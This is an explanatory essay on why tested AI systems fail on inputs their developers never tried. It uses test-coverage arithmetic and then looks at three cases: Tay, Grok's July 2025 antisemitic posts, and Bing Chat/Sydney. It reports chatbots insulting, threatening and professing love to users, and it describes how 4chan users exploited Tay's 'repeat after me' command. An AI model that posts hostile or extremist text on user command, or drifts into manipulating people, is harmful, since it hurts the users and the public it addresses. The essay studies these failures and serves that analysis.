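# Deployed AI failures triggered by inputs that testing had not covered

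## Why a system can pass its tests and fail in use

Developers test AI systems before release, but some still fail in public on inputs the tests did not include. Since 2015 this has happened to chatbots, search engines, photo libraries, driver-assistance software, driverless cars, and agents, which are AI models that pursue a task over many steps with tools such as a browser or a command line. The harm has ranged from embarrassment to deaths. Often the tests were serious and the system passed them. The failures came from differences between the inputs the developer tried and those that occurred in use, which simple arithmetic can describe.

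In a hypothetical example, a company installs a camera at the barrier of a car park, and software reads each number plate and lifts the barrier for cars that have paid. Before opening, the company tests the system on 3,000 cars over a few weeks of summer, and it reads every plate correctly. In January, a car arrives with wet snow over half its plate. The software misreads two characters, and the barrier stays down.

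An *input* is everything a system receives and acts on, which here is the picture of the plate. A chatbot's input is the user's message and the earlier turns of the conversation, a car's is its camera and radar data, and an agent's also includes whatever its tools return. *Test coverage* is the share of the kinds of input found in use that the developer tried before release. The company tried clean plates in daylight, and perhaps rain and dusk, but not snow. *Input shift* is a difference between the inputs in the tests and the inputs in use, such as the snowy plates that appeared in winter. The *trigger* is the particular input on which the system failed, here the snowy plate.

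The *failure class* includes the trigger and every other input on which the system would fail for the same underlying reason. If the software fails because it guesses whenever it cannot read a character, then the class includes characters hidden by mud, a bicycle rack or a tow bar as well as by snow. A company that changed the software to handle only snow would have made a *narrow fix*, which stops the failure on the trigger but not on the rest of the class.

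### The arithmetic of a perfect score

Sort all the inputs into kinds and number them with k. Let p_k be the share of the tests that are of kind k, q_k the share of real use that is of kind k, and f_k the rate at which the system fails on that kind. Then:

failure rate in the tests = Σ p_k f_k

failure rate in use = Σ q_k f_k

The software is the same in both lines, so the f_k are the same and only the weights differ. Subtracting the line for the tests from the line for use gives a gap of Σ (q_k − p_k) f_k. If the system fails equally often on every kind of input, the gap is zero whatever mix the testers chose, because both sets of shares add up to one. A shift towards inputs that the system handles well doesn't raise the failure rate either. The system does worse in use than in the tests only if some kind of input is more common in use than in the tests and also has a higher failure rate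 than the rest.

The extreme case is a kind of input that the tests never included. Say snowy plates are 0.1% of arrivals, the software fails on half of them, and it never fails on anything else. Then p_k = 0, q_k = 0.001 and f_k = 0.5. The failure rate is zero in the tests and 0.0005 in use, or 500 failures per million uses. A rival product that failed on only 1% of snowy plates would get the same test score but fail 10 times per million uses. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about language models: equal scores can hide very different behaviour on inputs that differ from the tested ones. The 500 failures are also spread unevenly across users. A driver from a village up the hill, with snow on the plate at one visit in five, gets stuck at one visit in ten.

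Software engineers have long called the set of q_k the operational profile. Musa (1993), in *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering*, defined it as a quantitative description of how people will use a system and proposed using it to guide testing. An earlier Bell Labs paper, *Application of Software Reliability Modeling to Product Quality and Test Process* (1990), compared the reliability its model predicted for a large industrial system with the reliability in a beta test, a trial before full release, and attributed the gap to a different operational profile.

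A language model's accuracy can depend heavily on the questions a user asks. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) cites an evaluation in which OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading-comprehension questions and 55.2% on another. If 90% of a user's questions were like those in the first set and 10% like those in the second, about 87% of the answers would be right. With the proportions reversed, the same model would get about 59% right.

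Testers do not simply set p_k equal to q_k, partly because they do not know q_k before release and partly because they have good reason to depart from it on purpose. Zhao distinguishes testing to find faults from testing to decide whether a system is fit for use, and compares them to a driving lesson, in which the instructor makes the learner repeat the hard manoeuvres, and a driving examination. Red teaming, in which people or programs deliberately try to make a system fail, is testing of the first kind. It finds faults, but the number of faults is a poor guide to how often users will run into them. In a study of nine large IBM products that Zhao cites, about a third of the observed faults each came up roughly once in 5,000 years of running. Removing a hundred of those would prevent 0.02 failures a year, while removing a single fault that comes up every five years would prevent 0.2.

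*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a 2026 paper from OpenAI, describes many safety tests as sampling a "deliberately distorted slice" of possible inputs and measures how this distortion affects predictions of misbehaviour. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues had an unreleased model write the next reply in real ChatGPT conversations, then used the results to predict which kinds of misbehaviour would become more or less common after release. Where the frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, they predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases. Predictions based on prompts that OpenAI had picked because they had caused trouble before were right in 7 of 13, about the same as chance.

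If a tester knows the share of each kind of input k in the tests (p_k) and in actual use (q_k), they can correct for a mismatch by weighting each test result by q_k/p_k. If the tests left out a kind of input, p_k is 0 and there is no result to reweight, so statistical methods cannot correct for the omission.

Someone has to decide how to sort inputs into kinds. Tunctürk and colleagues, who use the same weighted sum, ask the assessor to group inputs that are about equally difficult, which requires a fair idea of where the errors will fall. People's sense of which inputs are "the same" can mislead them badly. Zhao describes an experiment that changed only the format, not the meaning, of prompts to Llama-2-13B, an older open model. Accuracy varied by up to 76 percentage points. A tester who tried one format and then marked that kind of question as covered would have greatly overstated the test's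 coverage.

### Rare failures

Tests can also miss a failure because it is rare, even when they match real use perfectly. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) distinguishes between failures that appear because the inputs in use differ from those in the tests and failures that appear because there are far more inputs. Test sets typically hold hundreds or thousands of queries, while released models handle billions a day.

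A failure that happens at random once in a million uses has about a 10% chance of appearing at least once in 100,000 tests (1 − (1 − 0.000001)^100,000). At ten million uses a day, it happens ten times a day on average. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes the same limit for replayed conversations, since a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations will probably not appear in a sample of a million.

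The snowy plate is nothing like this. It causes a failure once in every 2,000 uses, which by the standards of software is frequent. Had the company drawn 10,000 pictures at random from a full year of arrivals, it would have expected about five failures, and the chance of seeing none would have been under 1%. More summer tests, on the other hand, would have found nothing at all, whether the company ran ten thousand or ten million. More testing is a remedy for rarity, if an expensive one. For a missing kind of input the remedy is a different test, and somebody has to think of it first. (Methods for forecasting rare failures, including that of Jones and colleagues, generally assume that tests and use share one mix of inputs.)

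### What a clean record proves

If a system passes n tests without a failure, the upper 95% confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. This is called the rule of three. If the true failure rate is f, the chance of n clean results in a row is (1 − f)^n, and setting that equal to 5% gives f ≈ 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The statistician Hanley stated the rule in a 1983 paper, and *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends it to surgeons, who might otherwise take a run of operations without a complication as proof that the complication does not happen.

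The rule holds only if the n tests are independent draws from real use or, in the terms of the National Academies' *Statistics, Testing, and Defense Acquisition* (1999), from the population of all possible scenarios of use, each at its true frequency. If the car-park company runs 100,000 tests in summer without a failure, the rule puts the failure rate at no more than 3 in 100,000. That bound is correct for summer, but the true rate over the year is 50 in 100,000, about seventeen times the bound.

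The best-known use of this reasoning is *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, which calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to demonstrate that they kill no more people than human drivers do. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Dividing three by that rate gives about 275 million miles, all without a death, for 95% confidence. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Allowing for deaths requires more driving. Estimating a death rate of that size to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, and showing that the cars were 20% safer than human drivers, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference, would take 11 billion. Google's fleet, the most prominent at the time, had driven about 1.3 million miles.

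Waymo's robotaxis drive themselves, with no human driver responsible, within a written set of conditions called an operational design domain. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had counted 271.3 million miles without a human driver, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injury or death than its benchmark for human drivers. That is strong evidence about the places where the cars drove. Those were five metropolitan areas without appreciable snowfall, including Phoenix, so the record doesn't establish how safely the cars would drive in a blizzard. The human benchmark also leaves out freeways.

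The RAND calculation also depends on the system and its use staying the same, including the environment and the pattern of driving. Lorenzo Strigini points out this assumption, while accepting the conclusion, in an exchange quoted by Derek Jones (2025) in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*. Each time a company updates its software or opens in a new city, it loses some of the benefit of its earlier miles. Engineers have to judge how much, since the formula does not give the amount.

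### How an input escapes testing

The p_k = 0 in the worked example can arise in more than one way, and a developer can also test the right input and still learn nothing from it. It helps to distinguish four causes of these failures because each needs a different remedy.

Sometimes a system fails on an input that nobody thought to test. The car-park company planned its tests in June, and nobody thought of snow. More money for testing would not have helped much, but the company might have thought of snow if it had asked a colleague from a colder town or read another operator's complaints file.

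Sometimes developers list an input but never test it. An engineer might write down "snow", for example, but the company skips the test because the system is due to open in September, before any snow falls. Outsiders can find it hard to tell whether an input was skipped or never considered, since developers seldom publish their test lists. The difference matters for blame and for the remedy, which for a skipped test is mostly more time.

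On the third route, the developer tested the input but did not measure the result that mattered, or somebody overruled that result. Perhaps the company drove snowy cars up to the barrier but logged only how quickly the software produced a reading, not whether the reading was right. Or perhaps a technician reported the errors and a manager opened the car park anyway. In reliability engineering, the oracle is the procedure that decides whether a failure has occurred, and Zhao notes that it can miss failures or mark acceptable results as wrong. Better coverage would not help here because p_k is already above zero, and the problem is that the company's recorded f_k is too low, or is correct but was ignored.

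The last route is an instruction. The company uses a sign at the entrance to tell drivers to clear their plates, so it treats q_k as zero and skips the test. But drivers still arrive with snow on their plates. A rule about use changes the inputs only to the extent that people follow it or something enforces it, so a developer who relies on one is predicting how people will behave, and that prediction also needs checking.

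Five questions connect a real failure to this analysis: what the developer tested, what inputs arrived instead, how the system failed, what the developer changed afterwards, and what people knew beforehand. The first two concern p_k and q_k, although outsiders can rarely put numbers on either. The third covers the failure and its consequences. The sums above ignore consequences, counting a barrier that stays down and a car that hits someone as one failure each. The fourth separates a narrow fix from a repair of the whole failure class, though sometimes the difference becomes clear only after the next failure.

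The fifth question is the hardest to answer fairly because almost any trigger looks obvious after a failure. A *foreseeable input* is one that a competent developer could have listed before release, either specifically or as a type, from what was then known. Snow in January would qualify, for example, because the season makes it predictable. Evidence that an input was foreseeable has to date from before the release, such as an earlier accident, a published experiment, or a warning in the developer's own manual.

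## Microsoft's Tay, 2016: users who set out to corrupt a chatbot

On 23 March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that wrote like a teenage girl, on Twitter and on the messaging services Kik and GroupMe. Microsoft aimed it at Americans aged 18 to 24 and advertised that it would get smarter the more they talked to it. Within hours, Tay was posting public messages that denied the Holocaust and praised Hitler. Microsoft took it offline less than a day after launch.

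Two days later, Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, gave the company's account in *Learning from Tay’s introduction* (2016). He wrote that the team had built in a lot of filtering, run extensive user studies with diverse groups, and stress-tested Tay under a variety of conditions. He said the team opened Tay to a much larger crowd on Twitter only after it was comfortable with how people were using the bot. According to Lee, the stress tests were meant "specifically to make interacting with Tay a positive experience". Testing for that is sensible in a product meant to entertain, but it is different from testing what someone could make Tay publish. Microsoft has never published the size of the studies or the list of abuses it had prepared for.

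Microsoft had released a similar chatbot, XiaoIce, in China in 2014. It had some 40 million users by Lee's count, and The Washington Post's *Trolls turned Tay, Microsoft’s fun millennial AI bot, into a genocidal maniac* (2016) reports that Microsoft hoped Tay would repeat its success. Even with that many users, XiaoIce's record was weak evidence about an English-language bot on Twitter. Its users were writing on platforms where censors deleted forbidden messages and people risked their accounts by posting them. Santa Clara University's *A Tale of Two Chatbots* quotes the journalist Peter Bright, whose intuition was that this restraint had protected the bot. Model View Culture's *Artificial Intelligence and the Virtual/IRL Divide* reports that XiaoIce's team had installed measures to screen out objectionable material, which is another possible explanation. XiaoIce may have met few hostile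 messages, or handled them better than Tay did, or both.

### Repeating or learning

The most detailed timeline comes from Exploring Possibility Space (2016), a blog that reconstructed the day from tweets and from threads on 4chan, an anonymous message board. Users of 4chan's politics board started a thread about Tay at 11:00 on the day of the launch. For almost six hours they baited the bot more or less at random, with comic results but little damage. At about 16:50 someone found that Tay would post whatever text followed the words "repeat after me". Five minutes later another user posted instructions on 4chan, with an example showing that the trick worked. By then Tay was tweeting too fast for any moderator to follow. Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)* gives a total of 96,000 tweets in 16 hours, an average of 100 a minute.

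The "repeat after me" function produced many of Tay's worst tweets, but not all of them. The Washington Post reported that when asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay answered that he had "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". A report from that week in the AI Incident Database, an archive of press coverage of AI failures, lists statements for and against feminism that Tay made within 15 hours.

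Tay may also have learned from its attackers and repeated their language in later conversations with other people. Microsoft suggested this in its first statement, quoted by Ingram (2016): "As it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate." MITRE, an American research organisation that keeps a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, makes the claim explicitly in an entry that lists Microsoft as the reporter. According to the entry, Tay used its conversations as training data, the attackers skewed that data through "repeat after me", and Tay then produced abusive language unprompted in conversations with innocent users.

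The blog's author first made the same claim but withdrew it within hours, having found no case in which Tay later reused text that a user had fed it. The Gervais tweet is not conclusive either. The author thought it looked like the ordinary output of a text generator that had drawn on a large body of writing and joined the wrong things together, which could have happened without an attack. The author also guessed, without access to the code, that "repeat after me" was a developers' tool that somebody forgot to remove. Lee wrote of a "critical oversight" but did not describe it.

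Tay repeated users' words on command, and it probably also learned from them, though nobody has published logs that show this. Microsoft could have stopped the repeating by removing one command, but if Tay also learned, users could still have fed it the same material in ordinary conversation.

### Blocked topics

Microsoft made its first repairs while Tay was still online, deleting tweets and apparently writing at least one fixed answer. Early in the day, Tay told a user that it supported Gamergate, a harassment campaign against women in the video-game world. Later it answered questions about Gamergate with one of a few nearly identical sentences condemning the campaign. Some prepared answers evidently existed at launch. Sinders (2016), in *Microsoft's Tay is an Example of Bad Design*, noticed that Tay had one about Eric Garner, a Black man whom New York police killed in 2014, but none about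 rape or domestic violence.

Lee promised to bring Tay back only when Microsoft could better anticipate malicious intent. On 30 March, Microsoft accidentally released Tay again while testing it. Tay posted some tweets about drugs, and the company took it down again.

Tay's successor, Zo, appeared a few months later. Microsoft programmed it to ignore politics and religion, but reporters from BuzzFeed News still got it to talk about both (Mind Matters, 2018). In its early months, Zo called the Koran "very violent" and described Windows as spyware. Blocking a topic, as Google had done the year before with a fault in its photo library, works only if developers have listed the topic, which they presumably had not done for Windows, and if the system recognises it however a user phrases it. Microsoft also made a broader change to how it released its bots. Eric Horvitz, then a managing director at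 Microsoft Research, told Fortune that the company now introduced them slowly and watched how they behaved as their audiences grew (Vanian, 2018, *Unmasking A.I.'s Bias Problem*).

### An input chosen because it works

Between the user studies and Twitter, Tay's users grew from invited participants to anyone with an account, and some of the newcomers wanted it to fail. The second change is harder to account for in the arithmetic of testing, which treats the share of each kind of input in use (q_k) as a fact about the world that a developer might estimate. Snow falls on number plates regardless of how well the software reads them, but the share of harmful inputs to Tay depended on its weaknesses, because attackers looked for an input that worked and told each other once they found it.

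As an invented example, suppose that one in 50,000 messages from friendly users begins with "repeat after me". In a day of 96,000 exchanges, Tay would receive about two. If instructions for exploiting the phrase then spread and 5% of messages use it, Tay would receive 4,800. Nobody could have predicted the second figure from a sample of friendly conversations, however large, because it depends on somebody discovering the fault.

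Another reason more testing with cooperative people would not have helped is that even a participant who typed "repeat after me" would probably have followed it with something harmless. Tay would have repeated it, and the test would have been recorded as a success. The command was dangerous only when the user meant harm, so the testing needed someone willing to act as a malicious user.

Going by the blog's timeline, a crowd of motivated strangers took nearly six hours to find the vulnerability, so a single outside tester working for an afternoon might well have missed it. An engineer with a list of Tay's commands would have needed minutes. Red teamers who know how a system works have that advantage over its future attackers, but only if someone has kept such a list.

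### Whether Microsoft could have expected it

Lee defended Microsoft in the post by saying it had prepared for many types of abuse but had overlooked this specific attack. He also argued that nobody can fully predict how people will misuse such a system without learning from mistakes.

Sinders, a professional chatbot tester and designer, responded the day after the launch that anyone designing a bot to talk to people on Twitter has to expect harassment, given the site's history, and that not planning for it was bad design. MIT Technology Review wrote that the episode should have surprised nobody at Microsoft. People who ran Twitter bots as a hobby already took precautions. In interviews by Sarah Jeong, excerpted by Boing Boing (2016), most described deleting offensive tweets by hand. One of them, Dubbin, said that filters alone were not enough because the bot Olivia Taters would still produce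 offensive phrases that they missed. Dubbin was also astonished that anyone would let a bot post as often as Tay did.

Most of this criticism dates from after the failure. Earlier hijackings are better evidence, but only if they were public before Tay's launch. NDTV's *Not Just Microsoft's Tay*, a reprint of a Washington Post article, describes Bot or Not?, a 2014 game whose bot learned from its conversations. A handful of players spammed it with racist messages, and it later greeted its maker, Anthony Garvan, with a slur. This very closely matches the account in which Tay learned its offensive language from users. However, Garvan revealed what had happened in an essay published the day after Tay's launch, so Microsoft could not have read it beforehand.

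Microsoft could have learned from a similar attack on Coca-Cola, which was public more than thirteen months before Tay. In early 2015 Coca-Cola invited people to reply to unpleasant tweets with the hashtag #MakeItHappy, and software turned the text into cheerful pictures made of letters and posted them from the company's account. Staff at Gawker built a bot that tweeted lines from *Mein Kampf* and tagged them. Coca-Cola's account republished pieces of the book until the company ended the campaign, as The Guardian's *Coca-Cola pulls Twitter campaign after it was tricked into quoting Mein Kampf* (2015) reported on 5 February. The software did not learn from users, but it republished what strangers gave it on Twitter under a famous company's name, as Tay did when told to "repeat after me".

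Lee and the critics were partly talking about different things. Lee was talking about the trigger, and it may well be true that nobody on the team had thought of hostile users using that command. The critics were talking about the kind of input, and they have the better case there, because by March 2016 a competent developer could have listed "users will try to make it post Nazi slogans" as a risk. Horvitz came close to conceding this in the 2018 interview, saying of the release that "we didn't plan for how it was going to perform in the open world". Vanian reports that Horvitz's staff had concluded the team overlooked basic good practice for chatbots. Simpler bots usually had a list of forbidden words, whereas Tay had no safeguard on the kind of material it would absorb. That is hard to reconcile with Lee's "a lot of filtering", unless the filters covered the data Microsoft used to build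 Tay and not what users told it afterwards.

### Grok, July 2025

Nine years after Tay, Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, praised Hitler on the same site, now called X. Grok replies publicly when users mention it in a post. On 8 July 2025 it published a series of antisemitic replies and at one point called itself "MechaHitler". xAI froze Grok's X account that evening, but people could still use the chatbot privately.

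xAI's explanation, which The Post Millennial's *Grok apologizes for update that spawned antisemitic, racist posts* quotes, was unusually specific. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, an update to code upstream of the bot added a set of old, discarded instructions to those Grok received. One of them told it that it was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct. The update was live for 16 hours and, according to the company, left Grok "susceptible to existing X user posts", including extremist ones. The underlying language model had not changed. Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content* adds that xAI removed the old code and reworked the whole system to prevent further abuse.

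Grok's failure resembles Tay's in that hostile users' words shaped what a company's bot said in public. Musk's first explanation, that Grok was too compliant and too easy to manipulate, fits this pattern. But X already had plenty of extremist posts and users who enjoyed provoking Grok before 7 July. In the car-park arithmetic, Tay met a new mix of inputs (the q_k changed), while Grok met much the same mix as the week before and failed on it more often (the f_k changed). The instructions are therefore more likely to be the main cause. The weakness they exposed, that the bot takes its tone from whoever is talking to it, belongs to the same failure class as Tay's, at least if Tay did more than repeat users' words.

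xAI had changed Grok's instructions twice. Czopek (2025) notes in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that over the weekend of 4 July the company published new instructions telling Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. That change was deliberate, whereas xAI described the update of 7 July as a mistake. The timing of the worst posts fits the 7 July update better, but the earlier instructions may have contributed. An outsider cannot separate the two effects without running the same conversations under each set of instructions.

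xAI could have run that comparison before the update went live. Microsoft would have had to imagine Tay's attackers, or hire people to play them. The posts that set Grok off were, by xAI's own description, already on X, so the company could have replayed a few thousand of them through the new code, much as OpenAI later did with old ChatGPT conversations.

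## Bing Chat, 2023: conversations longer than the ones tested

On 7 February 2023, almost seven years after Tay, Microsoft announced a version of its Bing search engine with a built-in chatbot. The chatbot ran on GPT-4, an OpenAI language model that was not yet public, and answered questions by searching the web and summarising the results. People had to join a waitlist, but two weeks later more than a million people in 169 countries had access, according to Microsoft's *The new Bing preview experience arrives on Bing and Edge Mobile apps*. By then, without an organised attack like the one on Tay, the chatbot had insulted some of its users, threatened others and told at least one that it loved him.

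Microsoft had tested Bing more thoroughly than it seems to have tested Tay. Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023) describes red teaming of the model by itself with OpenAI from late summer 2022, then several rounds on Bing, plus work by stress-testers who were not trying to break anything. Staff also wrote templates for conversations that might lead to harmful content. A program simulated the user, and GPT-4 labelled the results. These tests included conversations of more than one turn, but Microsoft has not published how long they ran. Its examples of harms are jailbreaks (prompts that talk a model out of its rules), harmful content, and claims that the search results don't support. Tests for these three harms might not flag a chatbot that keeps telling a married man it loves him.

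### The first ten days

By 14 February, users were calling the chatbot "unhinged" and argumentative (Pringle, 2023, *Microsoft’s ChatGPT-powered Bing is getting ‘unhinged’ and argumentative, some users say*). In a long conversation with the Associated Press reporter Matt O'Brien, Bing denied its past mistakes, compared him to Hitler, Pol Pot and Stalin, and claimed to have evidence tying him to a murder in the 1990s (O’Brien, *Is Bing too belligerent?*).

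Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at The New York Times, had seen screenshots of such exchanges and started his own on the evening of Valentine's Day. It lasted about two hours and ran to some 10,000 words, he told The Ringer (2023). Bing called itself Sydney, Microsoft's old codename for the feature, declared its love for him and insisted that he was unhappily married. When Roose changed the subject and asked for help buying a rake, Bing gave him a detailed list of things to consider, then went back to talking about love, according to WHYY's *Microsoft’s new AI chatbot has been saying some ‘crazy and unhinged things’* (2023). Roose had named Bing his favourite search engine a week earlier, but in a column republished by the NZ Herald he wrote that it was not ready for human contact.

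Microsoft explained the behaviour on 15 February in *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week*. It wrote that in sessions of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into replies outside its "designed tone". Microsoft gave two reasons: very long sessions can confuse the model about which question it is answering, and the model sometimes reflects the user's tone. The company added that a few sessions had lasted two hours and that some people were using the chatbot for social entertainment, which Microsoft "didn't fully envision".

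Bing could become defensive well before the fifteenth question, as O'Brien found after asking it only a handful of questions about its past errors. Some subjects could apparently trigger this behavior much sooner than ordinary conversation, which might not trigger it at all.

### The cap, and how rare 1% is

Within days Microsoft limited users to five turns per session and 50 per day, where a turn is one question and one reply. After the fifth turn the user had to clear the conversation. In *The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat*, the company wrote that the vast majority of users found their answers within five turns and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. Mollman (2023) reported in *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’* that Bing also began to give a stock refusal when asked about its feelings or about Sydney.

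The cap didn't rely on users to comply, unlike the sign asking drivers to clean their plates. It reduced the share of long conversations in use (q_k) to zero but didn't change the failure rate on them (f_k), so it was a narrow fix. It also prevented long conversations that would have gone well, and many users complained.

One per cent is ten times the share of snowy plates in the car-park example. In March a Microsoft executive, Yusuf Mehdi, put the total since launch at 45 million chats, with roughly three per session (Thurrott's *Microsoft Says Bing Has Now Crossed 100 Million Daily Active Users*). If a "chat" is one exchange, that makes about 15 million sessions in a month. One per cent of those is 150,000, or about 5,000 long conversations a day. The cap prevented most of them, so this is an estimate of what would have happened without it. By May Microsoft had counted over half a billion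 chats, which on the same assumptions would have meant more than 1.6 million long conversations.

Microsoft had also noticed trouble before 50 messages, in conversations that reached 15 questions. That is 15 messages if only the user's count, and about 30 if Bing's replies count too. A Microsoft spokesperson told Fortune that 90% of conversations had fewer than 15 messages (Prakash, 2023, in *Microsoft may limit how long people can talk to its ChatGPT-powered Bing*). By either count, between 1% and 10% of conversations reached 15 questions.

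Nobody outside the company knows how many of these conversations went wrong. Mehdi told NPR, in a story WHYY carried, that there were "literally a handful of examples" among up to a million testers. That is probably an undercount, since most people who get a strange reply from a search engine don't send it to a newspaper. Even if only one long conversation in a thousand turned hostile, there would be 150 hostile conversations among 150,000 long ones in a month.

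Microsoft soon began to relax the cap, first to six turns per session and 60 per day (Windows Central's *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further*). It raised the daily limit to 100 on 24 February (Digital Trends), and on 8 March it raised the limits to ten turns per session and 120 per day. Mehdi credited "steady progress with quality of experience", but Neowin (2023) noted that he gave no specifics. Microsoft later allowed 20 turns per session and 200 per day. Twenty turns is more than the 15 questions it had originally blamed, so by then the company must have been relying on something besides the cap.

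### Why a long conversation is a new kind of input

A language model of this kind has no memory between replies. Each time the user sends a message, software assembles a text for the model to continue. According to Microsoft, Bing's text consists of the user's message, the recent conversation, the top search results and Microsoft's own instructions.

At the first turn, that text holds the instructions, a question and any search results. At the second it also holds the first question and the model's reply, and by the twentieth it can hold nineteen earlier replies. In an invented example with 500 words of instructions, 20-word questions, 150-word replies and no search results, the instructions make up 96% of the text at the first turn. At the twentieth they make up 13%, and the model's own earlier replies make up 76%.

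Developers can train a model to give their instructions priority, so those instructions can have influence out of proportion to their length. But language models are first trained to predict how a text continues, and forty lines of quarrel are usually followed by more quarrelling. Microsoft's second explanation, that the model reflects the user's tone, is incomplete because the model also picks up the tone of its own replies. One sharp answer therefore makes another more likely. Roose's exchange about a rake fits this account well. Bing answered his question about garden tools normally, but its declarations of love were probably still in the input, and its next replies returned to them.

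Longer conversations would be riskier even if the risk per turn stayed constant. If each turn had a 1% chance of making a conversation hostile, and hostile conversations stayed hostile, about 5% would be hostile by turn 5, 14% by turn 15, and nearly 40% by turn 50. A tester who tried thousands of opening questions would correctly measure the 1% risk on the first turn, but not the higher cumulative risk in longer conversations.

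Inputs from long conversations are also hard to prepare in advance. A tester can write a list of first questions, but the input at turn 20 includes nineteen replies that the model must first produce. A person or program therefore has to hold the conversation. Microsoft had such a program, so the obstacle was not technical.

### Controlled experiments

Bing's case alone can't show that a model's earlier replies cause later failures, because users who talk for two hours also ask different things from users who have short conversations. Researchers have since separated the effect of earlier replies from the effect of what users ask, but they have mostly measured whether answers are correct, not whether they are civil.

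Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known experiment, reported in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*. They took 600 instructions from existing tests, covering six tasks such as writing code and solving school arithmetic, and split each into pieces. One problem asks how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, a simulated user first asks how long before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then gives the other facts one at a time. Across 15 models and more than 200,000 simulated conversations, scores averaged 39% lower when the information arrived in pieces. When the same pieces came together in one message, the models kept about 95% of their original performance, so breaking up the text had little effect by itself.

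Most of the drop came from inconsistency. Laban and colleagues ran each conversation ten times and compared good runs with bad ones. The score in a good run (the 90th percentile) fell by 16%, while the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled. The models tended to guess at missing details, commit to a full answer too early and then build on it even after the user supplied facts that contradicted it.

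This supports the part of the Bing account that says a model can be misled by what it has already written. The claim that Bing's instructions lost influence as sessions grew longer is plausible but has weaker support. In a smaller experiment with two models, Laban and colleagues varied the number of pieces from one to eight, and two were enough to cause the problem. They also found that models rely too heavily on the first and last turns and neglect the middle, which fits poorly with the idea that whatever comes first simply loses influence.

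Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) dispute this diagnosis in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*. They argue that the breakdown lies in the interaction, where the model misjudges what the user wants, and not in any loss of ability. Their method for reducing these misjudgments recovered much of the lost performance. On either view, a company that tests only with single, complete questions would miss the failure.

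*What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test of the mechanism. The researchers repeated the split-instruction experiment on five models, including the recent GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5, and all five still did worse when instructions were split across messages. Luna lost 13.7 points out of 100, and Qwen3-14B, a small open model, lost 22.4. The researchers then kept the user's messages from the finished conversations, replaced each of the model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged", and had the model write its last answer again. Scores rose by 2.7 points on average. In a subset of the tests, scores rose by 6.8 points when the replacements were padded to the original length and by 6.9 when they were short, so the benefit did not come from shortening the conversation.

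The average loss across the five models was 18.6 points, and replacing the model's own words recovered only about a seventh of it. That average combines large effects in both directions. Scores rose by 22 points on tasks that call software functions but fell by 13 on code, perhaps because an earlier draft of a program is worth keeping. The replacement corrected 51% of conversations that had ended in a wrong answer but spoiled 15% of those that had ended in a correct one. Some of these reversals are probably due to chance, since 17 of the 60 strongest single-reply edits that Li and colleagues reran gave inconsistent results. A cap like Microsoft's, which discards the whole history, would also help in some conversations and do harm in others.

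Other measurements from 2026 conflict on how much newer models have improved. In *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (2026), presenting the possible answers to medical questions one after another lowered accuracy by 29.4 points for Llama 3.1 70B, 16.8 for GPT-4o and only 2.3 for GPT-5.2. But in *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which uses real patients' questions and follow-ups, GPT-5's score fell from 75.2 to 59.0 after the first turn, a bigger drop than GPT-4o's. Patients' follow-up questions may be harder than their first ones, which would exaggerate the drop. Giving a model search results, as Bing did, does not prevent the decline either. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) tested several ways of doing this, and answers got worse over several turns with all of them.

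*The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (2026), a child-safety test, comes closest to measuring tone. In the weaker models, emotional support and boundary-setting often declined more over a conversation than content safety did. Several stronger models, including GPT-5 Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, stayed nearly level. A filter for harmful content would have missed much of the weaker models' decline, as it might have missed Sydney's declarations of love. In 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards could also weaken in long conversations.

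### What Microsoft could have known

Microsoft's claim that it had not fully envisioned people using Bing Chat for social entertainment is hard to accept, because the company had already released XiaoIce and Tay for people to chat with. The Bing team was building a search tool and may well have thought of its users as searchers, but a competent developer in 2022 could still have listed hours-long conversations as a possible use.

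A more specific warning came on 23 November 2022, when a user in India, Deepa Gupta, complained on Microsoft's support forum about a chatbot named Sydney. According to the post, Sydney had become rude after a comparison with a robot, and when Gupta threatened to report it, it replied "you are irrelevant and doomed". Microsoft later confirmed that it had been testing a chat feature under that codename in India since late 2020, and said what it learned had informed the new Bing. Mollman could not confirm that the quoted replies were authentic, but they closely resemble the ones from February. Willison (2023), a programmer who followed the affair, found the same arguing and gaslighting in them.

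The post is limited evidence because the Indian trial used earlier models and one complaint can't show how often the problem occurred. Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* points out that Gupta also swore at the chatbot and threatened it as the exchange went on. But this matches the pattern Microsoft described three months later, in which the chatbot's replies reflected the user's tone. The post was public on Microsoft's own site eleven weeks before launch, and it is unknown whether anyone on the Bing team read it.

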